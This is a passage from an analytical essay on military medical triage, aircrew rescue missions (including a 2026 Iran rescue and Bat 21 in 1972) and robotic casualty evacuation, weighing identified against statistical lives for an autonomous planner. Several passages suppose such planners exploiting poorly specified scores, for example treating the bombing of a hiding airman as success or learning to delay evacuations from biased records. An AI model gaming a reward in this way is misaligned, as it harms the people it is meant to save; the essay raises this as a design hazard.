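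Gross defends reverse triage on utilitarian grounds. Armies need fit troops to win, and he regards defeat as the worst outcome, though he thinks only a side with a just cause can appeal to military necessity. The argument is easier to accept for a large group of assault troops than for one soldier. Suppose stitching the gashed forearm first would delay surgery long enough for one of the bleeding soldiers to die. The expected loss would be 0.90 lives, so the stitched soldier would have to save more than 0.90 lives on average by returning to the fight. Nobody could estimate with much confidence how many lives that soldier would save.

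Reverse triage is close to the opposite of a duty to rescue, because it lets identified people die for the sake of victory and perhaps to save others whom nobody can yet identify.

Butler points out that reverse triage conflicts with Kant's view that people are ends and not merely means, and that it requires medics to accept the death of a patient they could have helped. It also appears to break Article 12, since being fit to fight is not an urgent medical reason. The most radical critics Butler discusses, Sidel and Levy, conclude that doctors should not serve in the military. Butler replies that no neutral medical force would have the training or the commanders' trust to replace military doctors.

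Gross also defends some preference for compatriots. In one of his cases, an American soldier and an allied Iraqi soldier have similar chest wounds, and the medics have only one chest tube. Participants in an American workshop chose the American "because he's our brother". Gross accepts this preference as a tie-breaker. If a compatriot is only slightly hurt and an enemy may die, he thinks the enemy should come first. He cites the "rule of rescue" here, although his definition is closer to the duty of easy rescue. Between these extremes, he thinks it may be permissible to save one compatriot instead of two strangers, because soldiers in a small unit have obligations like those within a family.

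Bobier and Hurst (2024), in *Battlefield Triage*, observe that supporters and critics of this favouritism both present their position as just. The comparison with families may excuse a medic who has lived alongside the wounded soldier, but it does not extend to a planner, which has no such bond. Gross's other argument, that favouring comrades preserves morale and fighting capability, could apply to a planner, but it depends on military benefit, which Article 12 excludes as a basis for deciding the order of treatment.

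### Casualties who have not arrived yet

Now suppose that the burned soldier is the only casualty, but fighting continues nearby. There is a probability *p* that two soldiers with abdominal bleeding will arrive soon after the three-hour operation begins. If the team can't interrupt the operation, both will die. Operating on the burned soldier saves 0.30 lives on average, and keeping the table free saves 1.80 × *p*. A planner that maximises expected value would keep the table free whenever *p* was above one in six.

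If *p* were 20%, the planner would let the burned soldier die while the operating table was empty, and four times out of five nobody would arrive to use it. The team did not face this risk when all five casualties were present, because it knew that other patients needed the table.

Doctors disagree about this kind of waiting. A civilian doctor told Seelig and colleagues that, in a pandemic, doctors must always consider the patients still to come, but that this does not mean withholding resources from those already there. *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel* reports that four military specialists treating local people had turned away severely ill patients they could have treated, because the work would have used up staff and supplies needed for many more patients with simpler conditions.

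The Red Cross commentary favours present patients in a related situation. An army that has to abandon its wounded in a retreat must leave some medical staff and supplies with them, as far as military considerations permit. If it retreats several times, it may have none left for the last soldiers wounded. The commentary still urges commanders to meet present needs without holding back staff or supplies for future casualties. This is weak support for a general rule against reserves, because the passage covers abandoned wounded and is an urgent recommendation that allows for military necessity.

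Much of the conflict disappears if the team can stop an operation partway through. It could begin operating on the burned soldier and switch to the bleeding soldiers if they arrived. On average this would save 0.30 × (1 − *p*) + 1.80 × *p* lives, which is better than keeping the table free for any *p* below 1. The doctors in the German study accepted that it can be ethical to end one patient's treatment for the sake of another with a much better chance. Doing so would still be terrible, and any blood already given to the burned soldier would be gone. But a planner that can recall a vehicle can often help the identified person now and still help others later with little loss.

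### An hour from call to hospital

On 15 June 2009, US Secretary of Defense Robert Gates set a rule for future casualties in Afghanistan. Helicopters were to bring critically injured US troops to a treatment facility within 60 minutes of the call for help, rather than the previous goal of two hours. *The Effect of a Golden Hour Policy on the Morbidity and Mortality* (Kotwal, Howard and colleagues, 2015) attributes the rule to an expected medical benefit and a belief that one hour was a matter of morale and moral obligation. The name "golden hour" comes from the surgeon R Adams Cowley, who used it to promote urgency, but researchers had struggled to confirm that survival depends on that hour.

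Dispatchers could not meet the standard just by choosing better among the helicopters they had. Suppose launching and loading take 15 minutes and the helicopter flies four kilometres a minute. The remaining 45 minutes allow a round trip of 180 kilometres, so a helicopter based at the hospital can serve only casualties within 90 kilometres. To cover a wider area, planners have to put more helicopters and surgeons in place before anyone is hurt. The military added Army helicopters and spread them out, brought in Air Force helicopters, simplified launch procedures and moved small surgical teams closer to the fighting. It also assigned more highly trained medics to the flights.

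The standard therefore protected statistical people when commanders positioned the fleet, and identified people once a call came in. It also added aircraft, which made conflicts between the two groups less frequent. When the Pentagon can send another helicopter, it doesn't have to choose between evacuating the casualty and delivering the blood, but a planner with a fixed fleet does. If that planner treated the hour as a hard constraint, it would divert the helicopter to the casualty whenever the casualty could reach the hospital within the hour, even though delivering the blood would save more lives on average.

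A strict constraint would also leave the planner with no permissible option on some missions. After the order, a quarter of the missions that Kotwal and colleagues examined still took more than an hour. Scoring the planner by the share of missions completed within an hour would avoid this, but it would give no credit for improvements on either side of the limit. On the Hawaiian planner's survival curve, a 90-minute transfer is far safer than a 120-minute one, but both would fail a one-hour test and receive the same score, so the planner would have no incentive to choose the faster one.

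### Did the order save lives?

Kotwal and colleagues studied 21,089 US military casualties that occurred in Afghanistan between September 2001 and March 2014. They had detailed flight and medical records for 4,542 of them.

| Measure | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Median helicopter transport time* | 90 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Missions completed within 60 minutes* | 24.8% | 75.2% |
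| Deaths before reaching a treatment facility, excluding minor wounds from the total | 16.0% | 9.9% |
| Deaths among those who reached one, with the same exclusion | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Deaths among all casualties | 13.7% | 7.6% |

*Casualties with detailed records only.

The overall death rate was already falling before 2009, so the order can't account for the whole drop. Kotwal and colleagues extended the earlier trend to the end of the study and predicted that 10.3% of all casualties would have died by then without the order. The actual figure was 8.6%. The difference of 1.7 percentage points, applied to 21,089 casualties, gives their estimate of 359 lives saved. The prediction's margin of error runs from 8.7% to 11.9%, which implies about 20 to 700 lives saved.

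Even that range assumes that the old trend would have continued and that the order caused the departure from it. The study had no comparison group without the order, and much else changed at the same time. For example, more patients received blood, and explosions caused a growing share of the injuries. Records of tourniquets and other care on the ground were incomplete. The study is good evidence that evacuation became much faster, and reasonable evidence that the changes together saved lives, but it can't show how many of those lives depended on the 60-minute limit.

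In the detailed records, patients who arrived within an hour died more often than those who took longer (10.9% against 8.4%), because they tended to have worse injuries. After adjustment for severity and period, 25.7% of critically injured patients with fast transport died before reaching care, compared with 30.2% of those with slower transport. Among critically injured patients, 6.8% of those who received a transfusion died before reaching care, against 51.0% of those who did not. Some of that gap arises because a patient has to live long enough to receive blood.

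Speed may also have had a drawback. Among critically injured patients, 9.1% of those who went first to a large combat hospital later died of their wounds, compared with 15.7% of those who went first to a small forward surgical team. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a planner that always chose the nearest surgeon could send some patients to the wrong place.

Hospital records alone can make delay look beneficial. *Is There A Golden Hour in Combat Casualty Evacuation?* found that, among the most severely injured patients who reached hospital, survival was four times higher when the journey had taken more than an hour. This is probably because the weakest patients on long journeys died on the way and so were missing from the data. A planner trained to predict survival from such records would learn to delay evacuating the most severely injured casualties.

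Shackelford, Del Junco and colleagues (2023), in *The Golden Hour of Casualty Care*, found stronger support for speed. Reaching a surgical team within an hour of injury was associated with a 66% lower risk of death in the first day (margin of error 18% to 86%). They measured the hour from the injury, whereas Gates measured it from the call, so a mission could meet his standard and still miss theirs.

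None of these results accounts for the other work that the extra helicopters and surgeons could have done. The estimate of 359 lives includes only what the casualties gained, not what other people lost. Gates's appeal to morale might justify some of that loss, because soldiers may fight better if they believe help will come within the hour.

### When the hour is out of reach

In Afghanistan, US helicopters could reach most casualties. Plans for a large war have to allow for long distances and an enemy that can shoot helicopters down. Stassis reports in *Blood supplies, autonomous systems shape US Army’s Indo-Pacific combat care plans* (2026) that Army medical leaders in the Indo-Pacific are testing ways to prolong care because the one-hour standard is difficult to maintain there. Quinn, a medical volunteer in Ukraine, writes in *The Future of Combat Medicine* (Quinn, Elenberg and Elster,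 2026) that evacuation may be delayed or denied and that Russia has targeted medical staff. He expects uncrewed vehicles to move some casualties and software to help with triage, but he also wants medics near the front to be able to give blood and perform some surgical procedures.

When patients stay at the front, medics must again choose between treating them and saving supplies for people who have not arrived. A medic who looks after one badly wounded soldier for two days may use up the blood and drugs the next casualty needs. The medic also can't assume that a helicopter will bring more, so the decision to use supplies on an identified patient is harder to reverse than it was when evacuation took an hour.

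Sending blood forward before anyone needs it helps statistical people, as the delivery in the helicopter example does. If the clinics could no longer count on flying their patients out, the blood might well save more than the 0.50 lives assumed in that example. Enemy fire would probably also raise each crew member's risk above 5% on both the blood run and the rescue. An Army planner would then have to decide how many people to put in danger for the casualty and how many for patients who have not yet been wounded.

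## Rescue missions for downed aircrew

In April 2026 the United States sent 92 troops into Iran to bring out one injured airman. Unlike triage, which sorts people who are already hurt, a rescue mission endangers healthy people who would otherwise be safe. A commander can look up the name of everyone on the mission, but nobody can tell in advance which of them will die if it goes badly, so the rescuers who would die are statistical people.

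### Two men down in Iran

A shoulder-fired missile hit the F-15E fighter, call sign Dude 44, before dawn on 3 April. Its pilot and weapons officer ejected and landed about five miles apart. The military calls the weapons officer only "Bravo". The missile had damaged his parachute, and he hit the ground at an estimated 70 to 100 miles per hour. Ynet's *Broken back, no food, Iranian forces closing in* (2026) describes how he climbed towards a 7,000-foot ridge with a broken back, arm and shoulder.

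Rescuers reached the pilot first, in a daylight operation in which 21 aircraft spent seven hours over Iran. *‘I’d love to keep that a secret, Mr. President’* (Cooper, Toropin and Amiri, 2026) reports that Iranian fire hit an A-10 attack aircraft that was keeping in contact with him. The A-10's pilot flew it to a friendly country, found that he could not land it and ejected. Gunfire also hit a rescue helicopter and slightly injured its crew.

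The CIA confirmed Bravo's hiding place the next morning, and rescuers brought him out almost two days after the shootdown. About 1,500 Iranians were within ten miles of the area, and a television presenter had announced a bounty for the Americans' capture. The second operation used 155 aircraft, including 64 fighters, 48 refuelling tankers and 13 rescue aircraft, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. deployed ‘armada’ with more than 150 aircraft to recover downed aviator* (2026). Many were decoys that circled places where Bravo was not. CBS News' *Trump to hold news conference on Iran after U.S. airman's rescue* reports that the operation used more than 200 munitions. Two transport planes then got stuck in wet sand. Lighter aircraft flew everyone out, and the Americans blew up the transports.

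No American died. At the White House press conference afterwards, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "death from above" for Iranian soldiers who came near the airman, but gave no death toll. A count that treated every life equally would have to include those soldiers, though a military planner would almost certainly leave them out.

President Trump called the order risky because it could have ended with "100 dead as opposed to one or two". In Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the event, he also says that some military professionals preferred not to go and that he understood why.

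### How much risk one life can justify

Suppose the second operation raised Bravo's chance of survival by 80 percentage points. If only lives count and only the 92 troops were in danger, the rescue was worth attempting as long as each one's risk of death was below 0.80 ÷ 92, or about 0.9%. Aircrew were in danger too, and with 300 people exposed, the limit falls to about 0.3%.

If the danger was a single disaster that would kill 100 people, the figure Trump gave, its probability had to be below 0.8%, or one in 125. He gave no probability, but the first operation had already lost an A-10 and the second depended on heavy transports taking off from a sandy field, so it's hard to believe the risk was that low.

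The mission may have been too risky even though it succeeded. An operation with a 10% chance of disaster will succeed nine times out of ten, so a commander who judged such missions only by their results would usually conclude that they were safe.

The 80 points may also be too high, because Bravo might have survived as a prisoner. North Vietnam released 591 American prisoners in 1973. If capture was more likely than death, the rescue may have added only 30 points to his chance of survival, and the limit for the 92 troops would be about 0.3% each. The planner would then need to assign some value to sparing a person captivity, which a count of lives leaves out.

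The aircraft could have been used for other missions. Trump said that US forces had made more than 10,000 combat flights over Iran in 37 days, or about 270 a day, so 155 aircraft represented more than half of an average day's flying. The effect of diverting them is hard to express in lives, since much of the other work was bombing.

### Bat 21

The best-known search of the Vietnam War went far worse. On 2 April 1972, early in a North Vietnamese invasion of the South, a missile destroyed an American electronic-warfare aircraft with the call sign Bat 21. Lieutenant Colonel Iceal Hambleton, its 53-year-old navigator, was the only one of the six crew members to survive. He landed among the advancing troops. Darrel Whitcomb, a pilot who directed air strikes in the same war, tells the story in *The Rescue of Bat 21* (1998).

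On the first day, gunfire brought down an Army helicopter that had gone to help. Three of the four men aboard died and the fourth was captured. Four days later an Air Force rescue helicopter went down with all six of its crew. By the usual count, eleven men died in the search, two were captured and five aircraft were lost. Commanders gave up on helicopters, and a US Navy SEAL, Thomas Norris, went in overland with South Vietnamese commandos. Norris and one of the commandos, Nguyen Van Kiet, brought Hambleton out by sampan about eleven days after he was shot down.

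The search also left some of the searchers in need of rescue. Mark Clark was helping to look for Hambleton when a missile hit his aircraft, and Norris's team had to rescue him too. A planner should include this risk when it estimates the expected harm of the first mission. If each mission has a one in three chance of stranding another person, and the rule requires a mission for that person as well, one survivor leads to an average of 1.5 missions.

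The rescue also endangered people outside the rescue force. To protect Hambleton, the Air Force restricted artillery and air strikes within about 27 kilometres of him, an area of some 2,300 square kilometres. South Vietnam's 3rd Division was trying to stop the invasion there. An American adviser to the division complained that it could not fire at urgent targets while the enemy advanced. Nobody can say how many South Vietnamese soldiers died as a result, or which ones. They were statistical people, and the usual count of eleven deaths does not include them.

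The record looks much better across the whole war. According to Earl Tilford's official history, *Search and Rescue in Southeast Asia*, the Air Force's rescue service saved 3,883 people, including allied troops, and lost 71 rescuers.

| Operation | People recovered | Rescuers killed | Aircraft lost in the rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force rescue service, Southeast Asia | 3,883 | 71 | 45 |
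| Search for Hambleton, 1972 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| F-15E crew, Iran, April 2026 | 2 | 0 | At least 3 |

That is about 55 people saved for each rescuer lost, a ratio that a planner maximising expected value would readily accept, even if many of the 3,883 would have lived anyway. But the average includes pickups with no enemy nearby and would have badly understated the danger around Hambleton in 1972, so a planner has to judge the next mission on its own risks.

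### What the doctrine requires

Pentagon policy ranks preserving the lives of "isolated personnel", people cut off from their unit who may have to survive or evade capture, among the department's highest priorities. That is less absolute than the slogan that nobody is left behind. The joint manual on personnel recovery, Joint Publication 3-50, lists five tasks: report, locate, support, recover and reintegrate. Commanders must prepare for all five before anyone is missing, by training crews, equipping them with radios and setting up centres to coordinate searches.

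Preparing for rescue missions is a firm duty, but launching one is a matter of judgement for commanders, who have to weigh the threat to the recovery force and the effect on other operations. They may delay a mission, change its method or refuse it. The manual gives no figure for how many rescuers one survivor is worth.

The April operations followed this pattern. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the regional recovery centre declared the event and US Central Command planned the pilot's rescue. Hegseth and Trump then approved that mission and, separately, the second one, and they could have refused either. The closest equivalent in an autonomous planner would be to give the survivor's life extra weight and leave the final decision to a human. A hard constraint requiring a rescue attempt would remove the discretion that commanders used in 1972 when they stopped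 sending helicopters after Hambleton.

### Survivors as bait

An enemy who knows rescuers will come can wait for them. In Vietnam, gunners learned to leave a downed airman and his working radio alone, and to hold their fire until a helicopter was hovering over him.

Suppose a planner multiplies the survivor's life by a weight *w* and launches whenever

$$w \times q > D$$

where *q* is the improvement in the survivor's chance of living and *D* is the expected number of rescuers killed. If *q* is 0.5 and *w* is 1, the planner will accept up to half an expected death. If *w* is 10, it will accept up to five, so an enemy who knows the weight can arrange the guns to kill nearly five rescuers on average for each survivor left as bait. Under a hard constraint there is no upper limit.

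The planner could reduce the danger by treating the survivor's continued freedom as evidence of a trap. Suppose it initially puts the probability of a trap at 20%, and that an enemy setting one would leave the survivor alone, while any other enemy would capture him within a day 70% of the time. If he is still free after a day, the probability of a trap rises to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30), or about 45%. A planner that ignored this would wrongly raise its estimate of the rescue's chances the longer the survivor stayed free.

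Something like this worry may have delayed the rescue of Bravo. Cockatoo's garbled machine transcript of a Fox News report seems to describe a suspicion, lasting until the CIA confirmed who was on the mountain, that Iran was luring special forces into an attack. The evidence is weak, but waiting for confirmation makes sense. Before flying, US aircrew file personal details that rescuers can use to check a voice on the radio. This check can establish that the survivor is genuine, but not that the area around him is free of enemy forces.

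The Americans also flew decoys that drew Iranian searchers to the wrong places. The decoys probably reduced the risk to the 92 troops but required many more aircraft.

### Keeping prisoners from the enemy

An enemy can question a captured airman, put him on television or trade him. Bravo told CBS, "Never let a lack of motivation put you on Iranian TV." He was also a colonel (D'Urso, 2026, *New Details About DUDE 44 Shootdown Emerge in First Interview of WSO*), and a senior officer is a more valuable prisoner. Hambleton had served with US nuclear missile units, so his knowledge was a reason to fear his capture.

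Expected value can include these harms if analysts can estimate them, and the harms can be large. In 2011 Israel released 1,027 prisoners in exchange for one soldier, Gilad Shalit. One of the prisoners, Yahya Sinwar, later led Hamas in Gaza and helped plan the attack of October 2023.

But Shalit's case does not straightforwardly support rescue. He was such a valuable captive because Israel was willing to give up so much for him, which is an example of the rule of rescue. A planner that counted the expected ransom would be using one exception for identified people to justify another. Rescuers can also be captured, as two Americans were during the search for Hambleton. Iran could have taken far more captives from the 92 troops beside two stranded transports than by capturing Bravo alone.

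Preventing an airman's capture is a different aim from saving his life. The Israeli army's Hannibal directive, in force from 1986 to 2016, allowed troops to fire on a soldier's captors even if this endangered the soldier. A planner rewarded for preventing capture but not for keeping the airman alive would score bombing his hiding place as a success.

### The confidence of those who fly

Caine gave a different reason. He called the first rescue the fulfilment of a promise to every American in uniform, and said the two airmen were tenacious because they trusted the rescue forces: "They always knew that we would be ordered to go get them." If crews fly better because they expect rescue, a rescue also benefits people who are never shot down. Gates made a similar argument for his one-hour evacuation standard.

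Researchers could in principle measure this benefit by comparing how crews fly, or how many leave the service, when rescue forces are within reach and when they aren't. Caine's statement can't replace that research, because he was praising an operation he had just helped to run.

By a rough calculation, the extra confidence would have to save about two lives elsewhere to offset the mission's expected losses. If each of the 92 troops faced a 3% risk of death, an average of 2.76 would die. Subtracting the 0.80 that Bravo stood to gain leaves a net loss of 1.96 lives. Over 10,000 flights, the extra confidence would have to prevent one death per 5,000 flights, which isn't absurd.

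But a benefit of this size might come from the whole policy, and most of it might survive a single refusal. Trump himself said that such missions are usually not attempted. Even Caine qualified his promise, saying that the United States would recover its people anywhere "when we want to". Crews who already know that commanders sometimes refuse may keep their confidence if the refusals are rare and the reasons are good. A planner should therefore count only the confidence that crews would lose from this particular refusal.

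If confidence were the only benefit of rescue, a planner could abandon an airman whenever nobody would find out. Designers who dislike that result must think rescue also matters for some other reason.

The promise of rescue reassures crews only if they know about it, but then the enemy knows too and can use survivors as bait. Commanders could promise a serious attempt without revealing the losses they would accept, though a weight stored in software may be harder to keep secret than a general's judgement.

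If aircrew had to choose before anyone was shot down, they would probably accept a strong duty to rescue at Vietnam's average rates of rescue and loss, because each of them was far more likely to be saved by it than killed by it. They would have good reason to reject a duty so strict that it required sending another helicopter for Hambleton after the first losses. The bargain is also uneven, like the one between miners with different jobs, because fighter crews mostly receive the protection while helicopter crews and ground teams provide it.

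### What comrades owe each other

Reciprocity can also mean a debt for what someone has already done. Bravo went into danger because his commanders sent him, so they owe him a serious effort to get him back. This reason would hold even if the war ended the next day and no other crew ever heard what had happened.

An expected-value calculation leaves out such a debt because it includes only the consequences of a choice, and the risk Bravo accepted last week does not change those. Designers who wanted the planner to respect the debt would have to add an explicit weight or constraint for it.

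The debt doesn't obviously favour the missing person, however. The rescuers have also taken risks for their country, and so have the ground troops who lose air support during a search. The soldiers of the 3rd Division were fighting on the same side as Hambleton in the same battle, so if service creates the claim, they had one too. A debt can also have limits, and Hambleton later said of his rescue that it was a terrible price to pay for one life.

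Unlike the division's soldiers, rescue crews have volunteered for this particular danger. Their motto, as Caine quoted it, is "these things we do that others may live". Because they volunteered, it is fairer to ask them to take a large risk, much as it is fair to ask firefighters to enter a burning house. But a planner shouldn't count their deaths for less, because that would exploit the people most willing to help.

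### Solidarity

Verweij thinks that comparing individual claims cannot justify the rule of rescue, and looks for a justification in the community instead. He distinguishes two kinds of solidarity. In the first, people share costs because everyone gains, as in a cooperative insurance scheme. The aircrew's bargain is an example. In the second, which he calls constitutive solidarity, people feel a threat to some members as a threat to the whole group, and standing together is part of what makes them a group.

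Verweij uses the example of a mining town. He argues that the danger to a trapped miner threatens the community only symbolically, since the town will survive his death, but that abandoning him because prevention saves more lives would be a real threat to it. This argument applies at least as well to a squadron, whose members train together, depend on one another and tell stories about earlier rescues.

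Part of the value of solidarity could be included in an expected-value sum. Solidarity makes groups more cohesive, and cohesion might save lives in later fighting, although the planner would have to avoid counting the same benefit again as confidence. Verweij also thinks that solidarity has value in itself, because it gives meaning to people's lives together. Measuring later survival would not capture that value. A designer could assign it a number, but the number would be a moral judgement about how many lives the community should give up for it.

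Verweij doesn't think solidarity justifies spending everything a community has on the person in front of it, since saving lives matters too. Solidarity also depends on who belongs. He worries that a person's popularity or family connections could decide whether others help, so he rejects the rule for public health care. The Bat 21 rescue shows the same problem in war. Out of genuine solidarity with Hambleton, the Americans restricted the fire protecting thousands of South Vietnamese allies, whom that solidarity didn't include.

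Solidarity is a reason for a squadron to accept danger for one of its own, but it is a much weaker reason for a planner that serves a whole coalition to put other units in danger for that person.

### A boat with nobody aboard

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and a drone boat rescued its pilot. Novelly and Demarest (2026), in *U.S. F-16 goes down near Hormuz, pilot rescued by drone boat*, report that this was the second time in the war that a Corsair, a 24-foot boat made by Saronic, had recovered aircrew. They do not make clear whether a person steered the boat.

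In the first rescue, in June, a Corsair drone boat picked up the two crew of an Apache helicopter off Oman after about two hours in the water. DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026) calls the boat autonomous in its headline, but military officials said an operator was piloting it from afar, according to AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*. Saronic says a Corsair can carry out a mission with minimal human interaction, though people remain involved through a data link, according to TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew*. Neither rescue is known to have involved software choosing to save someone.

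Using a rescue boat with no crew still changes the decision. If the boat raises a pilot's chance of survival by 80 percentage points and puts nobody in danger, the rescue is worth 0.80 lives minus the value of whatever else the boat could have done. Expected value and a duty of easy rescue then both support sending it, unless the boat has other lives to save. An enemy also has less reason to use the pilot as bait, because destroying the boat would kill nobody on board.

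People are still in some danger. In June the Corsair carried the Apache's crew to another place on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. This reduced the risk by moving the dangerous part of the helicopter's work farther from the enemy.

A Central Command spokesman explained the choice of the Corsair by saying that rescuers use the best asset that is closest and quickest. That may well be right for a pilot in the sea, but it resembles the closest-unit rule, which planners with foresight can beat because sending the nearest boat leaves its area uncovered. TWZ suggests stationing such boats along flight paths across the Pacific. Once they are in place, a planner that sends one to a pilot in the water will have to account for the crews still flying over the area it left.

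## Casualty evacuation by drones and ground robots

Eleven people died in the search for Hambleton, and an uncrewed machine could have spared at least some of them. Rego's *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime* applies this reasoning to wounded enemies. A commander who once weighed an enemy's life against the lives of four medics may now have to weigh it against about $35,000 of equipment and a small security risk.

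That is roughly what NICE will normally pay for a single QALY, and a young soldier who survives may gain dozens. If armies could replace lost robots immediately, they would have little reason to leave anyone behind. But Ukraine, which now uses such robots every day, doesn't always have enough of them, and the same machines also carry food and ammunition to other soldiers.

### Ukraine's ground robots

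Near the front in Ukraine, small attack drones that pilots steer by video (FPV drones) hit most things that move. In Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine’s Frontline* (2025), the army's chief surgeon says that evacuation by armoured vehicle has become practically impossible, so the one-hour standard can't be met. Soldiers interviewed for Euromaidan Press's *Wounded warriors can wait months for evacuation* say that some casualties wait weeks or months.

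Evacuation by robot was still sporadic in mid-2025, according to Ukraine's defence minister (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 7,000 missions in January*). Robot missions of all kinds then rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 19,969 in July (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions*, 2026).

Most of this work is supply. The Third Army Corps carried out more than 18,000 robot missions in the year to June 2026, moving 4,500 tons of cargo and more than 600 wounded soldiers (Kohanets, in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*). That is about one casualty for every 30 missions. Individual evacuations vary a great deal:

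| Mission in early 2026 | People brought out | Length of the successful run | Robots lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53rd Brigade and First Medical Battalion | 1, on the 11th attempt | 5 hours 58 minutes, over 64 km | 2 |
| 25th Airborne Brigade, near Pokrovsk | 2 | 6 hours | None reported, though a drone hit the robot |
| 57th Brigade, Vovchansk | 1 | Nearly 12 hours | None |

The first case comes from ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026), the second from Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground drone takes direct FPV hit* (2026), and the third from *Evacuation Under Fire* by Ukrinform, whose reporters watched the mission. In 2025 a robot company in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal that it had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one through an operator's mistake. These figures can't give a reliable loss rate per person recovered, because the 60 missions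 may have included supply runs and units have more reason to publicise a rescue than the loss of a robot carrying a casualty.

People steered the robots. At Vovchansk, a pickup truck took the robot to a launch point, where the robot set off along a pre-programmed route. A pilot at a control point then guided it around craters and debris for hours. Robots still need this help because crossing a battlefield without a pilot takes a lot of computing. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that designers can put the computers on the robot, which makes it more expensive, or keep them elsewhere and depend on a radio link.

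Some danger to rescuers also remains. The pickup's crew had to drive towards the front twice. When another robot from the 57th Brigade fell into a snow-covered mine crater, soldiers from a nearby mortar position went out and pushed it free, Gwara Media reports. A planner that assigned no risk to an uncrewed mission would overlook the danger to these people.

### Evacuation by air

In October 2026 Ukraine's 92nd Brigade released video of a heavy six-rotor drone lifting a wounded infantryman from his position. The brigade called it the first such evacuation from any front line. *Last-Hope Evacuation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) gives the fullest account. The soldier, callsign Magura, had amputated his own legs after a Russian drone dropped a munition on him, and had spent 491 days at the position. Drones brought him food every four or five days. Several attempts to evacuate him with ground robots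 had failed.

The mission took up to two months to plan. The day before, the military sent Magura a harness and a video showing how to strap himself in. Smaller drones drew the attention of the Russians, who shot one down. The large drone flew him 15 km in more than an hour, and a ground robot took him another 8 km. A pilot from Magura's own brigade flew the large drone and an operator drove the robot, according to h.ua's *ЗСУ вперше у світі евакуювали пораненого бійця з передової гексакоптером* (2026). The corps commander said that "dozens of people worked to save one", so the rescue diverted much more than one drone from other work.

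Other evacuation aircraft are still being tested. The Ukrainian company Skyfall has handed over StarGate, a drone with a protected stretcher, for trials. DroneXL (2026) reports that US soldiers took part in a demonstration of a heavy-lift evacuation drone during an exercise with NATO allies.

US Africa Command plans to test an autonomous air ambulance in Morocco early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2026. Trevithick (2026), in *Autonomous Cessna Caravan Air Ambulance To Be Tested By U.S. Military*, describes a single-engine Cessna with software from Merlin Labs, which has a $500,000 contract for the demonstration. The aircraft is supposed to take off, fly to a remote site, pick up a simulated patient and return without a flight crew or a remote ground station. Merlin says the software will plan the route from an operator's instructions and change it to avoid hazards. The test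 will show whether the aircraft can make the journey, but not how a real patient would fare without a medic.

### What else the robot could carry

The 53rd Brigade was trying to reach a soldier behind enemy positions, and eight attempts had already failed when the First Medical Battalion joined in. Suppose evacuation would raise his chance of survival by 80 percentage points. After eight failures, a planner with no other information might estimate that the next attempt has about a one in ten chance of success, so it would save about 0.08 lives on average.

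Suppose the robot could instead carry supplies, sparing two soldiers a journey on which each has a 1% risk of death. That would save an expected 0.02 lives, so a planner that maximises expected value would try again to rescue the casualty. The robots already lost matter only as evidence of how dangerous the route is.

The answer changes if the army can't replace the robots it loses. An article from the Lowy Institute mentions one robot that made 18 supply trips in a month. If soldiers made those trips instead, the expected loss would be 18 × 0.02 = 0.36 lives. Two robots were lost in eleven attempts, so each attempt had roughly an 18% chance of losing a robot, which equals an expected loss of about 0.065 lives. Adding the 0.02 for the missed supply run brings the total to 0.085 lives, slightly more than the attempt's expected benefit.

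The risk that a crew would have taken during the rescue therefore falls partly on the soldiers who must carry supplies afterwards, and they are statistical people. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that these losses force Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs. The figure of 4,000 is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally since 2022 is only 3,213.

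The First Medical Battalion rejects this way of thinking. "It doesn't matter how much equipment we lose", it said after the eleventh attempt. Taken literally, that is a hard constraint, with no limit on how many robots can be lost. A medical battalion can probably follow such a rule more easily than an infantry brigade, which also has to feed its soldiers.

Units often avoid the choice by using one robot for both jobs. At Vovchansk the robot delivered food to the front and then went to collect the casualty. A drone specialist with the 93rd Brigade, callsign Electric, told Euromaidan Press that this makes more sense than building a dedicated ambulance, partly because a supply robot runs every day and is known to work. A robot that would otherwise return empty can carry a casualty with little effect on anyone else, beyond the extra time and battery power needed to reach the casualty.

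Aerial drones can also keep someone alive until a robot is available. The Standard describes a unit that sends stranded soldiers syringes of medicine and explains remotely how to use them. This helps an identified person with a fraction of the resources an evacuation requires.

When a unit can't both evacuate casualties and deliver supplies, its commanders decide which to do. At Vovchansk, the battalion commander set the day's tasks, which included sending a second robot to retrieve a damaged mortar. Ukrainian units don't seem to have a fixed rule for how many supply runs an evacuation is worth. Every position needs food and only some have wounded, so the Third Corps's ratio of one casualty to 30 missions does not mean that it puts supplies first. The long waits for evacuation don't mean this either, since the danger of the route often explains them better than a lack of robots.

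A points scheme may influence these decisions. The 57th Brigade earned 385 points for robot missions in the first week of February 2026, and the military orders robots through the same scheme. If a supply run earned more points per hour than an evacuation, a unit would have a reason to prefer the supply run, much as a planner follows its reward.

### Dangers to the casualty

A casualty on a robot usually travels alone. In Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, a medical company commander explains that treatment on the way is limited and that the robot may have to stop near another Ukrainian position if the casualty needs urgent care. Most robots carry the wounded in an open metal cargo box. A battalion commander told Euromaidan Press that someone lying on their back could choke on vomit, that a soldier with a leg injury may be unable to keep the leg raised, and that two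 of his men don't fit in the box.

If the radio link fails, the robot may stop in the open with the casualty on it. Units therefore use several links, such as Starlink satellites, mobile networks and local wireless relays, which makes each robot more expensive. Operators can also move a robot under cover when they expect to lose the signal.

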